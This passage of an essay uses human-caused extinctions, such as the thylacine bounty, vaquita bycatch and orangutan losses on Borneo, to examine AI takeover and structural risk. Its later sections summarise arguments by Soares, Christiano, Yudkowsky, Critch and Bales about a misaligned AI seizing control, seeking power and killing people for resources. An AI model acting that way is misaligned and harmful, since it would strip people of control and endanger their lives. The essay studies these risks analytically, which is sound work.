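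Mexico's record is harder to blame on a lack of concern. The compensation in 2015 came to more than $1 million for each vaquita then alive. VaquitaCPR had a determined team and government support, and failed because the animals couldn't tolerate capture. The government also has little control over what buyers in Asia will pay for a swim bladder. But it was able to keep nets out of at least a small area with the blocks, and it used them only when about ten vaquitas remained. The 2026 rules look more like a choice to accept a higher risk to the species in exchange for fishing income.

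That choice fits the definition of indifference, but it isn't callous. Families who depend on the nets lose much of their income when the nets are stopped, while the people who buy the shrimp and swim bladders give up very little. CIRVA (2026), the committee of scientists that advises on the vaquita's recovery, recommended that the environment ministry appoint a liaison between fishing communities, scientists and the authorities. Rojas-Bracho wants fishermen to switch to gear that vaquitas can survive.

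Fishermen took so many underwater recorders in 2019 that scientists couldn't estimate the vaquita trend for that year. But in 2025 local fishermen helped gather the recordings, and 17 young people from San Felipe trained as vaquita observers. In July 2026 Mexico's fisheries agency sealed its information about the vaquita for 12 years, according to *Día Internacional de la Vaquita Marina, nada que celebrar* (Méndez, 2026).

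## The thylacine and other species killed on purpose

Unlike the moa or the baiji, the thylacine died out after a government had paid people to kill it. It was a striped, wolf-like marsupial that lived only in Tasmania by the time Europeans settled there in 1803. Estimates of its population at that time range from 2,000 to 5,000.

The settlers brought sheep and soon accused the thylacine of killing them. The Van Diemen's Land Company, which raised sheep in the north-west, offered bounties on its Woolnorth estate in 1830 and again in 1839, according to the University of Tasmania's *The Real Thylacine?* A person's opinion of the thylacine could depend on whether they owned sheep. In *James Grant turns tail, or Woolnorth tigers run rampant in the mind*, the historian Nic Haygarth describes James Grant, a surgeon and naturalist who helped ship the first living thylacines to the London Zoo in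 1850 and offered a reward for live specimens. Grant changed his mind about the animals after he rented Woolnorth to grow wool.

In the 1880s the price of wool fell and many farms failed. A Times Higher Education review of Robert Paddle's history of the thylacine describes how the rural lobby then pushed a government bounty on the animal through parliament. It passed in 1886 by 12 votes to 11. The National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of thylacine* records that the government paid £1 for each adult and 10 shillings for each juvenile from 1888 to 1909. The usual count is 2,184 carcasses, although other counts range from 2,063 to 2,207. Hunters may have killed up to twice as many as the government paid for. Payments fell from about one every two days at the scheme's peak to a single payment in 1909.

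The evidence that thylacines were a serious threat to sheep was weak. Paddle found only six published accounts of thylacines preying on sheep, the last from 1871, and no official report on the Tasmanian sheep industry listed the animal as even a minor threat. Feral dogs, drought and bad management probably caused most of the sheep losses. Some thylacines that lived near pastures may well have killed sheep, but by the late 1800s most lived away from the best grazing land.

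People also knew that the thylacine was in danger. By the late 1870s Tasmanian naturalists accepted that it was extremely rare, though later bounty payments suggest that they underestimated how many were left. The University of Tasmania's *Natural Phenomenon* notes that a 1928 law still listed the thylacine as "wholly unprotected". It gained full protection on 10 July 1936, and the last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo 59 days later.

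### Whether the bounty was enough

Bounty payments fell suddenly after 1905, which some researchers have taken as a sign of an epidemic. Paddle argued for this explanation in *The thylacine's last straw*. An earlier population model had also predicted that the species would survive the bounty, so another cause seemed possible.

Prowse, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *No need for disease*, tested this with two kinds of model. The first included only thylacines, their shrinking habitat and the recorded kills. Thylacines died out in about 27% of runs that started with 2,000 animals. With 3,000 or more, they always survived, and their numbers partly recovered after the bounty ended. The team then doubled the kill and assumed that inbreeding and a shortage of mates hurt small populations. Under these assumptions, a starting population of 2,000 always died out, but one of 4,000 died out in 20%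 of runs. Adding a severe epidemic between 1906 and 1909 raised the 20% to 78%.

The second model also included the thylacines' prey, kangaroos and wallabies. Sheep competed with these animals for grass, so the thylacines had less to eat. In this model, thylacine numbers fell by an average of 52% by 1886, before the government had paid any bounties. The bounty could then drive them extinct without an epidemic. Even with moderate competition from sheep, this model produced extinction about as easily as the thylacine-only model did with a severe disease.

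That makes disease unnecessary as an explanation but doesn't rule it out. Melbourne Zoo lost 16 thylacines to an unknown illness between 1901 and 1903, although Prowse and colleagues know of no clear case of a sick one in the wild. The model also depends on how much thylacines relied on large prey, which zoologists dispute, and on competition from sheep, which is hard to demonstrate in experiments. It leaves out the thylacines that hunters killed before 1886. The National Museum of Australia's *Hunter poses with dead thylacine, 1869* puts the number killed by hunters between 1830 and the 1920s at 3,500 or more, so hunting may have caused some of the decline that the model attributes to sheep.

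If the model is roughly right, an unforeseen side effect contributed a good deal to even the best-known deliberate killing of a species. The farmers who complained about thylacines had been unintentionally depriving them of food for decades.

### What the bounty payers wanted

A bounty pays for dead animals and sets no number to be left alive. Tasmania's bounty covered juveniles and animals caught far from any valuable flock, which went well beyond protecting sheep. But the reward stayed at £1 as thylacines became harder to find, and a government determined to wipe out the species would have offered more for the last few. The scheme also ended while some were still alive. Haygarth (2025) found that bushmen were still reporting them in the remote north-west in the mid-1920s.

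The people who paid bounties for thylacines probably wanted to stop losing sheep and didn't mind if the species went extinct. That is close to indifference, except that the policy was designed to kill thylacines. The case is also a poor example of structural risk, because a government could have stopped paying at any time. One changed vote in 1886 would have defeated the government bounty, although sheep farming and private rewards would have continued.

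The Falkland Islands wolf, the islands' only native land mammal, had a similar history. It had no fear of people, and Charles Darwin, who visited in the 1830s, reported that men killed it by luring it with meat in one hand and stabbing it with a knife in the other. He predicted that it would soon be extinct, like the dodo. Fur traders killed many, and sheep farmers then poisoned the rest. The last known one died in 1876.

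### Smallpox and rinderpest

Governments have since organised campaigns whose stated aim was to leave no survivors. The two that succeeded were against viruses.

In 1967, when smallpox still infected more than ten million people a year, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the work during the Cold War. Mass vaccination missed some people, so health workers increasingly searched for each outbreak and vaccinated everyone around it. The virus infected only people, so it could not persist in animals. India raised its reward for reporting a case as cases became rarer, and in 1978 the WHO offered $1,000 for a report of one anywhere in the world. The last natural infection had already occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the virus remained only in laboratories.

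Rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle and wild relatives such as buffalo, shows what happens when a campaign stops early. Vaccinators nearly cleared it from Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, but it survived in a few remote areas and spread widely again in the 1980s. The next campaign targeted the remote areas with a vaccine that could survive without refrigeration, and trained local people to carry it to herds that vets couldn't easily reach. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and governments declared the disease eradicated ten years later.

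Laboratories still hold both viruses. Bioethics Today's *Deliberating Over Ending Two Species* describes the long argument over whether to destroy the two known stocks of smallpox, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. Part of the hesitation is over whether people should deliberately eradicate any species.

### The screwworm's return

The New World screwworm, a fly, is the animal people have tried hardest to eradicate. It lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its maggots eat the living flesh. It mainly infests cattle, but also wildlife, pets and occasionally people.

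The main method is the sterile insect technique. Workers breed the flies in factories, sterilise them with radiation and drop them from planes in enormous numbers. A female mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring.

Suppose an area has a million wild males and a million wild females, and a population left alone would multiply fivefold each generation. (The numbers are invented.) Planes release nine million sterile males per generation. Only one male in ten is now fertile, so the next generation has 5 × 1/10, or half, as many wild flies. With 500,000 wild males against the same nine million sterile ones, only one male in 19 is fertile. The number of wild females then falls as follows:

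| Generation | Wild females |
|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 2 | about 132,000 |
| 3 | about 9,500 |
| 4 | about 50 |
| 5 | 0 |

Unlike hunting, this method works better as the animals become rare, because the last wild females have almost no chance of meeting a fertile male.

The United States considered the screwworm eradicated in 1966. But flies kept arriving from Mexico, and the United States recorded 95,000 cases in 1972, so the eradication campaign moved south. By the early 2000s it had cleared Mexico and most of Central America, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *New World Screwworm* (2025), but it never cleared South America.

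In 2023 Panama and Costa Rica reported a new screwworm outbreak, and the fly spread north through every country in Central America and into Mexico. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, reports more than 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human cases in those countries by October 2026. The first case of the US outbreak, in June, was in a three-week-old calf in Texas. Charles (2026) reports in *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* that officials confirmed more than 100 US cases in November, over half the total so far. The outbreak now covers parts of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, all of which restrict animal movement.

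*New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) describes a shortage of sterile flies. A new plant in Texas, due to open in April 2027, should be able to release 300 million a week. Even people who want the fly gone disagree over what they will give up to get rid of it. Some ranchers want another halt to live cattle imports from Mexico, which still has more than 1,500 active cases, but the US agriculture department has refused.

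### The debate over deliberate extinction

Editing the fly's genes might make it extinct. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes the options. Scientists have already bred a strain whose female larvae die unless they get the antibiotic tetracycline. Factories could use it to raise only males, which would make the existing method cheaper. They could also release the males without sterilising them, so that their daughters would die while their sons passed the trait on for a few generations. A gene drive would pass an edit to nearly all offspring for many generations, but it would still need research and approval.

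The 19 contributors included ethicists, ecologists and conservation biologists, and most of them found the case for wiping out the screwworm convincing. The fly causes great suffering, it doesn't seem to be ecologically vital, and its return suggests that only complete eradication would last. The contributors weighed this against whatever value a species has in itself, and concluded that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely".

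They judged two other cases differently. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, arguably a stronger reason to act than anything the screwworm does. But ending malaria requires eliminating only the parasite, so they saw no need to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry it. They would accept a gene drive to clear invasive rats and mice from islands, where these animals threaten rare birds, only if the risk of exterminating the species worldwide was negligible.

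A bounty like Tasmania's would easily fail these tests. Members of the group later wrote in a Hastings Center essay, *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, that "mere economic interest would not suffice". Others may be less strict. Colossal Biosciences' *As the Screwworm Returns to Texas* promotes the company's 2026 proposal to eliminate the fly from the United States with a gene drive. A drive is hard to confine to one country, so the decision would also affect people elsewhere. Kaebnick and colleagues would normally give local communities the most say over releasing modified organisms, but they think full extinction may be an exception.

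### What difference intent makes

Deliberate extermination seems to be rare. Invasive species and habitat loss were the main causes of the 912 recent extinctions that Saban and Wiens analysed. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the rest were intended, but there are few familiar examples. They include the thylacine, the Falkland Islands wolf and the Guadalupe caracara, a bird of prey that goat herders on a Mexican island shot and poisoned until it was extinct around 1900.

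In all three cases people were protecting livestock. They did not object to the animal until they thought it threatened something they wanted, as Grant's change of mind illustrates. An AI system that killed people because they were in its way would resemble these farmers more than a ship's crew with rats on board. Smallpox is different because the virus itself was killing people, but people still eradicated it to stop a harm.

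People often fail to wipe out a species they want gone. Australians once paid bounties on the common wombat, and it is now a species of "least concern", according to Australian Geographic's *Iconic Australian animals that once had a bounty on them*. People have tried to get rid of rats for centuries, with far more effort than anyone put into killing moa. Rats survive because they breed quickly and live almost everywhere, and because most of the people killing them only want to clear their own building.

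Whether people intend to wipe out a species matters most for its last survivors. Hunters who want meat or money have little reason to cross a mountain range for a few animals, and farmers have no reason to kill predators where there are no sheep. Animals in remote places can therefore survive for a long time, as woolly mammoths did, although the moa's mountain refuges did not save it. In an eradication campaign, most of the remaining work is in those remote places. Smallpox searchers followed the virus to Somalia, and rinderpest vaccinators walked to herds that roads didn't reach because an earlier campaign had skipped them. Nobody searched for the thylacine that way, and some lived on in north-west Tasmania for at least 15 years after the bounty ended.

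## Great apes: habitat loss and partial protection

Writers on AI mention great apes more often than any other animal, as in Russell's gorilla problem and Bostrom's remark about chimpanzees. Yet no great ape species has died out in recorded history. People have taken much of the apes' land and killed many of them, but some people also care about apes and spend money to keep them alive. The apes can therefore help show how much good a little care does, which the moa and the thylacine can't.

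### Orangutans in cleared and standing forest

Habitat loss is only part of the harm to orangutans on Borneo. Voigt, Wich and colleagues (2018), in *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans*, estimated that the island lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. They used field surveys to model orangutan density across the island, and satellite data to see where people had logged the forest, cleared it or replaced it with plantations.

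Logging, clearing and plantations affected half of the orangutan population. Numbers fell fastest where people cleared the forest, but those places accounted for only a small part of the total loss. Many more orangutans disappeared from forest that was still standing, including partly logged forest, because most orangutans lived there. In a hypothetical case, if 90% of 10,000 orangutans on cleared land die and 30% of 200,000 in standing forest die, the losses are 9,000 on the cleared land and 60,000 in the forest.

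Voigt and colleagues infer that something besides land-use change was reducing the population, and note that earlier studies had found hunting to be a major cause. Satellites can't detect hunting, so the evidence for it has to come from other sources. *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times*, a study of the Malaysian state in northern Borneo, cites an estimate that people kill several thousand orangutans a year, for meat or in conflicts, and eat about half of them. At 3,000 a year, that would be 48,000 deaths over the 16 years, a large part of the loss, but not all.

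People kill more orangutans near forest that has recently become industrial farmland, according to *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo*. Villagers also tend to hunt them for meat more often where there is less forest nearby and where farms cover more land but earn less. A plantation company may therefore share responsibility for orangutan deaths in forest it did not clear.

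Borneo's orangutan population has fallen, but the size of the loss is less certain. In 2007 *The Costs of Exclusion*, an article on conservation and local communities, put Sabah's orangutans at 11,000, about a fifth of Borneo's total, which implies about 55,000 on the whole island. That total is hard to reconcile with a loss of more than 100,000 between 1999 and 2015, unless most of those animals were already gone by 2007 or the older surveys had missed a great many.

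*Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* found that about 78% of the orangutans' range on Borneo lay outside protected areas. Companies held rights to turn 25% of the range into oil palm or timber plantations, and another 24% belonged to no concession. If land use continued as before, nearly all of these two areas, together 49% of the range, would lose their forest. The researchers considered this forecast conservative because it assumed that forest in the rest of the range would survive and ignored hunting and mining.

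Orangutans can nevertheless live alongside a timber industry. *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia* concludes that lightly logged forest can support them, and surveyors in 2002 had found about 4,500 in one group of commercial forest reserves. Wich says in The Leakey Foundation's *In 16 years Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans* that they can survive to some extent in a mixture of plantations and forest, "but only when they are not killed". Keeping them alive may therefore not require giving up all the timber, but it does require preventing the killing. iDiv (2018), a German research centre, noted that researchers still needed to find out why people killed orangutans.

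Hardly anyone involved wanted orangutans gone. Companies wanted timber and palm oil, and villagers wanted meat or safe crops. But unlike the mammoth hunters, they acted while scientists were publishing population counts and conservation groups were campaigning to protect the animal. Some villagers may not have known how rare orangutans had become. Governments and large companies had much less excuse, and they seem to have foreseen the harm and accepted it.

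### What it took to save the mountain gorilla

Mountain gorillas live in two areas of forest near the borders of Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Their population has grown from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000 now, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The last complete total was 1,063, with 604 in the Virunga Massif and 459 in the Bwindi-Sarambwe forest, according to Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world's last remaining population*.

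The International Gorilla Conservation Programme (IGCP, 2025) expected results in 2026 from a new census of Bwindi-Sarambwe. At the end of September, a Ugandan wildlife official said the preliminary data showed further population growth, but the final figures were still to come (Xinhua, *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts*, 2026).

This recovery took decades of work by park authorities, vets and three governments. It also had income from tourists, who pay to trek into the forest and watch gorilla families that are used to people. Nearby communities receive a share of the money. The Ugandan official told Xinhua that this gives residents a reason to see the gorillas as a livelihood rather than a threat. Groups near the Bwindi park plant trees for firewood, medicine and crafts, so that people have less need to cut wood inside the park. One organiser told the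 Associated Press that the number of gorillas is growing but the forest is not (ABC News, *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out*, 2026).

Protection has also been deadly for rangers. About 130 died in attacks in Virunga park between 1996 and 2013, during armed conflict in eastern Congo, Africanews (2016) reports. Armed groups there make money by burning the forest for charcoal. Tourism also puts gorillas at risk because they can catch diseases from people, which the Ugandan official counted among the biggest threats to them.

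The IUCN's new assessment scores each population against a full recovery across its historical range. Mountain gorillas score only 25%, and Senckenberg warns that their gains could quickly reverse without continued protection. Grauer's gorilla, a closely related subspecies in eastern Congo, scores 15%. Its population has fallen by about 60% in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. That implies a loss of about 10,000 gorillas, more than 20 times the number that mountain gorillas have gained since the 1980s. Some populations held steady, including those in two areas that local communities manage.

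Conservation has had other successes. In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, Bolam and colleagues (2021) used expert judgments to estimate that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 extinctions since 1993. Over the same period, 15 species died out or probably did. The estimate suggests that conservation can prevent many extinctions, though nobody can check what would have happened without it, and experts in the field may overrate its effect.

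Mountain gorillas were probably one of the easier cases for conservation. About 1,000 of them live in two forests, so they need far fewer guards than orangutans, which are scattered over much of Borneo. Gorillas also attract tourists as few other animals do.

### The argument over slight care

Some writers think an AI that took control would destroy humanity. Others expect it to care about people at least as much as people care about apes, which they think might be enough to keep humanity alive.

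In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that an AI that gave people no weight at all would destroy humanity completely. Fishers and road builders, by contrast, may care a little about the animals they harm.

Soares argued that such an AI would kill people because it could use the energy stored in living things. It might also take the sun's energy, and then the Earth would freeze. It would have another reason to act against people, because anyone able to build one superintelligent system might build a rival. Soares answered the objection that people haven't killed all the cows or horses by noting that the number of horses fell sharply once cars replaced them. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. People would also be safe with an AI that liked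 having them around, but Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. An AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people, but keeping the Earth livable might delay it by only a month or so. If an AI would give up so little by sparing humanity, even a tiny preference for human survival or for human extinction would be enough to decide the matter.

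Christiano thinks a preference like this is likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people readily spend much more on protecting nature, or on honouring gods they doubt exist. He expects AI systems to acquire their preferences in a messy way, and says he knows of no intelligent system that would reliably care nothing about the civilisation that made it.

Christiano estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths. His main worry was conflict between powerful AI systems, in which one side could lose the war by delaying for a few days. A weaker AI might also kill people while taking over, either to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless. Or an AI might have a goal that conflicts with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. He considered each of these more likely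 than an AI that didn't care about people at all killing them for their resources.

Soares conceded in reply that he thought an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected it to create an improved "facsimile" of humanity, and counted that as killing us. He also doubted that AI systems would fight long wars over resources, because he expected a single system to gain a decisive lead quickly.

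Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares develop the facsimile argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference just because the idea is common in its training data. Even if one of its billions of preferences was for free people to get what they want, they argue, the others would affect how it acted on that one. They compare this to people who love nature but would remove the parasites that eat animals alive. The case for eradicating the screwworm is similar.

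An AI that cared a little about people could still act on that preference in ways they would hate. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish to destroy humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, to show that "caring a little" covers a huge number of outcomes, few of them good for us.

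Another commenter thought the danger of a rival superintelligence gave an AI little reason to kill everyone, because assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take about as few resources as keeping that person alive. A different commenter guessed that after a takeover by misaligned AI there was a 50% chance that more than 99% of people would die and, if so, a two-thirds chance that everyone would, which puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three. This commenter later lowered these estimates.

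### What a billionth has bought

If a trillionth of humanity's resources is $100 a year, a billionth is $100,000 a year. People spend more than that on great apes, since it would pay only a small part of the bill for rangers, vets and survey teams for mountain gorillas alone. Christiano is right that people pass this test, but that doesn't show that a billionth is enough to do much for great apes.

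In one forecast in the Sabah study, plantations replace another 57,140 square kilometres of orangutan habitat on Borneo between 2010 and 2025. Suppose a plantation would earn $500 per hectare a year (an invented figure), and someone paid the owners that amount to leave the forest standing. A billionth of human resources, or about $100,000 a year, would save 200 hectares, which is two square kilometres. Saving all 57,140 square kilometres would cost about $2.9 billion a year, nearly 29,000 times as much.

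That is still only about 0.003% of humanity's resources, which people could have afforded but didn't choose to pay. Orangutans were in trouble because their land was worth far more than a billionth of those resources to somebody else, not because people cared about them less than a billionth.

Similarly, an AI that cares a little about humanity will spare it only if doing so takes fewer resources than the AI is willing to give up. The treatment of great apes doesn't show how much an AI would have to give up. Christiano's estimate depends on how many resources an AI could find elsewhere in the universe and how soon it could reach them. If he is roughly right, care too weak to save a forest on Borneo could still be enough to save humanity. But an AI that was confined to Earth for decades and needed its land and electricity would have to give up much more.

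Money also has to reach whoever is doing the harm. To protect a single porpoise species, the vaquita, Mexico paid fishers $74 million in compensation over a two-year gillnet ban. That was about 370 billionths of human resources a year, and the vaquita kept declining. People who love orangutans don't control the companies that clear the forest or the villagers who hunt. No one controls all of humanity's resources, so people who use a small share of them to protect a species can't stop everyone else from harming it. A single AI in full control wouldn't have this problem, but if several AI systems were competing, some might care about people without being able to protect them. This fits Christiano's own view that conflict between AI systems is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

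### When the care arrived

Most of the concern for orangutans seems to have come late. *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* reports genetic evidence that Sabah's population fell at least tenfold, probably within the last one or two centuries. It suggests that Borneo's swamp forests had sheltered large numbers of orangutans because hardly anyone hunted there. In the 19th century, people began extracting wood and other forest products from the swamps, and hunters and trophy collectors followed. The mountain gorilla population had likewise already fallen below 620 when its recovery began.

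Orangutans declined partly because concern for them came late, when it could only help the animals that were left. But more than 100,000 disappeared after 1999, when plenty of people already cared. The concern was also too weak, or the people who cared had too little power.

An AI might recognize the harm it could do sooner than people did. People had hunted apes for a very long time before anyone counted them or worked out how slowly they breed. An AI built by people would know from the start that humans exist and roughly what they need to live. If it cared about them even a little, it would not have to discover the damage afterwards, although it might still harm them before protecting them if it was in a hurry or under threat.

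The treatment of great apes is some evidence against the idea that caring only weakly about a species must lead to replacing it with a distorted copy. People who protect gorillas mostly try to keep them living in wild forests much as they did before. They treat the sick and accustom some families to visitors, but they don't try to breed gorillas that enjoy tourists. Dogs are a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares, because people bred wolves into animals that suited people. But nobody has yet had the power to redesign gorillas at will, so their treatment so far can't show what even their admirers would do with that power.

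### Why a surviving remnant is still a disaster

The survival of great apes as species didn't help the ones that people killed. If the human population of eight billion fell tenfold, as Sabah's orangutan population did, 800 million people would remain. Humanity would be in no danger of extinction, but there would be over seven billion fewer people. Whether those people had died or had never been born would depend on how fast the population fell. Borneo's orangutan population has fallen fast enough since 1999 that a great many must have died.

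The survivors would also not necessarily be safe. Mountain gorillas depend on governments to keep guarding the parks and on tourists to keep visiting, and they cannot influence either. People in that position would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, even if they were healthy and well fed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining humanity to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because of everything people could otherwise have done with the universe.

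Christiano doesn't dispute that losing control would be terrible. He says the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he cares about both survival and building a flourishing civilisation. The two sides disagree much more about how many people would die than about whether to prevent a takeover.

How many people would die still matters. Another commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that everyone will almost certainly die, if the evidence doesn't support it, would mislead them about what they care about most. Soares replied that many of them would, on reflection, care about more than that, and that he expects most futures after a takeover to involve something he would plainly call death.

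## Whether the cases fit structural risk or AI takeover

People caused the eight losses below in quite different ways, although the animals fared badly in all of them.

| Case | Who acted | What they wanted | What they knew | Who could have stopped it | What the capability gap contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice age mammals | Many small bands, over centuries or millennia | Meat | Probably only that game was getting scarcer | Nobody | Weapons and group hunting |
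| Moa | At most about 2,000 settlers | Meat and eggs | Probably that moa were vanishing nearby | Nobody with authority over all the hunters | Hunting skill, against birds with no fear of people |
| Hawaiian lowland birds | A few canoe crews, whose rats did much of the harm | A new home | Almost nothing | Nobody, once the rats had landed | The canoes |
| Passenger pigeon | About 1,000 professional hunters, plus dealers, farmers and sportsmen | Money, food, sport | Little in 1857, a good deal by the 1880s | Several states together, or Congress | Railways and the telegraph |
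| Baiji | Fishers, shippers and dam builders | Fish, transport, electricity | Officials and scientists knew for decades | The Chinese government, with difficulty | Hooks, electric fishing, engines |
| Vaquita | Fishers, and buyers in Asia | Shrimp and totoaba | Officials, scientists and fishers knew | The Mexican government, in part | Nylon nets |
| Thylacine | Parliament, sheep companies, bounty hunters | Fewer dead sheep | Naturalists knew it was rare | Parliament, as far as the public bounty went | Paid hunting, and sheep that ate its prey's grass |
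| Orangutans on Borneo | Companies, villagers, governments | Timber, palm oil, meat, safe crops | Governments and large companies knew | Governments, in part | Industrial logging and farming |

Two of the columns hardly vary across the cases. Apart from the Tasmanian sheep farmers, few people set out to get rid of an animal, and people always had abilities the animal couldn't match. The cases differ mainly in how many people took part and whether anybody could have stopped them. Someone who focuses on those differences will tend to call the extinctions structural, while someone who focuses on the one-sided relationship between people and animals will tend to see a takeover.

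### The structural reading

In 1881 about 1,200 people made a living by trapping passenger pigeons. None of them planned the birds' extinction, and all of them lost their trade because of it. If one trapper had quit out of pity for the birds, others would have caught most of the pigeons he spared. Likewise, if one fishing crew in the upper Gulf of California had sold its nets, the vaquitas would have been in nearly as much danger as before.

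Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, calls processes like this "robust agent-agnostic processes" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). Such a process tends to run its course whichever people or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to go somewhere else is sometimes easier than persuading one member to leave it.

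The pigeon trade fits this description closely, because newcomers replaced anyone who left. When trappers quit an open-access trade, those who remain catch a little more each day, the extra profit attracts others, and soon there are about as many trappers as before. Ice age hunting had no such mechanism, as far as anyone knows, and could continue despite a band quitting only because so many bands took part. In the invented example of a herd of 10,000, 40 bands take 4% of the animals a year while the herd can grow by 3%. Suppose the remaining bands don't take the share of those that stop hunting. If one band stops, the herd takes about 590 years to fall to 50 animals, instead of 530. If ten stop, the herd no longer shrinks.

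Persuading a quarter of the hunters would therefore have saved the herd in this example, but not the pigeons. AI companies are probably more like the pigeon hunters, because if a quarter of the companies slowed down for safety, the others could take their customers.

Moa hunting is the best evidence that structural harm doesn't require indifference, since the settlers themselves suffered from the loss of the birds.

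The structural reading fits the thylacine poorly because a single parliament set the public bounty. It also only partly explains the other cases. For example, competition among trappers explains why they kept killing pigeons, but not why the pigeons could not stop them.

### The takeover reading

Moa took no part in the settlers' society and gained nothing from it. The settlers had their own aims and decided which birds to eat and which forests to burn, and the moa couldn't influence either decision. The number of hunters mattered to the moa only because it affected how many moa were killed. People who lost control to AI systems could end up in a similar position, whether there was one such system or a million.

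Bales makes this reading more precise by separating two kinds of power. "Power-over" is the ability to make others do things they otherwise wouldn't, and "power-to" is the ability to get things done in the world. An AI system with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to seek power-to. People wouldn't necessarily lose power as a result, because one party can gain power-to without taking it from anyone. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. But some ways of gaining power-to use up things that others need, and some ways of using it make the world less habitable for them. Plantation companies on Borneo, for instance, wanted the land where orangutans lived, not power over the orangutans.

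Bales also points out a limit to the argument that AI systems would seek power over people. On this argument, they would do so to use human labour and to prevent people from interfering. A system far more capable than people might not need human workers or be threatened by human interference, in which case it would have neither reason to seek power over us. The argument is therefore strongest if AI capabilities are neither too weak nor too strong, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone.

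The animal cases suggest that being useless and harmless to people does little to protect a species. Settlers killed moa for meat, although they didn't need the birds' labour and the birds didn't threaten their settlements. The baiji died out because it lived where people fished, although hardly anyone wanted anything from it. Bales acknowledges this kind of danger, noting that very capable systems might change the world in ways that bring risks of their own. Such systems would also have one less incentive to avoid harming people.

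The extinctions are much better evidence about what can happen to the weaker party after a takeover than about how a takeover would begin. When people reached New Zealand, they already had nearly all the abilities they needed to exterminate the moa, so they didn't first have to win power in a struggle or be given it. Most of the debate about AI takeover concerns an earlier stage, when people still hold power and AI systems might acquire it.

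### Two labels for two questions

A third view, which seems to me the most accurate, is that the two labels answer different questions. "Structural" describes how the harm arose among the powerful, while "takeover" describes who held power over whom. Both labels fit the passenger pigeon, because trappers had power over the birds but were themselves caught up in a market that none of them controlled.

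Critch similarly argues that humanity's destruction by AI could be attributed to the combined behaviour of many agents, or to the competitive pressure that shaped what they all did. He compares these explanations to chemical and biological descriptions of the human body, which are both correct and suggest different treatments. Both explanations are about the agents that did the damage, but a takeover also involves the position of those who suffered it.

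One-sided power and structural causes do not always occur together. Tasmania's thylacines faced something close to a single decision-maker, so the cause was not especially structural, even though power was one-sided. The First World War, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe used as an example of structural risk, had strong structural causes, but the states that suffered were also the states that mobilised, rather than a separate, weaker party.

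AI could combine the two, as the pigeon trade did. Bales notes that many AI systems with modest goals might together take away people's influence without any of them aiming to, but does not examine this possibility because modelling it would require a separate paper. The animal cases are most relevant to this possibility.

### The dispute over the categories

Some researchers doubt that structural risk is a separate kind of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) treats it mainly as a perspective on any risk, which involves asking how incentives made the harm more likely. On this view, one can ask how important the structural causes of a particular risk are, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

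Accidents and misuse can both have structural causes. Clarke and Whittlestone describe the Uber crash as partly an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence, and partly the result of pressure to keep up with competitors. If a company publishes a language model to improve its reputation and somebody uses it to spread misinformation, the harm is misuse with a structural cause. Some risks arise without incompetence or malice. For example, competent companies might hand over more and more decisions to AI because they can't otherwise stay in business.

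Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, goes further and argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and "misuse" suggests that someone intended it. Krueger expects neither, on the grounds that almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

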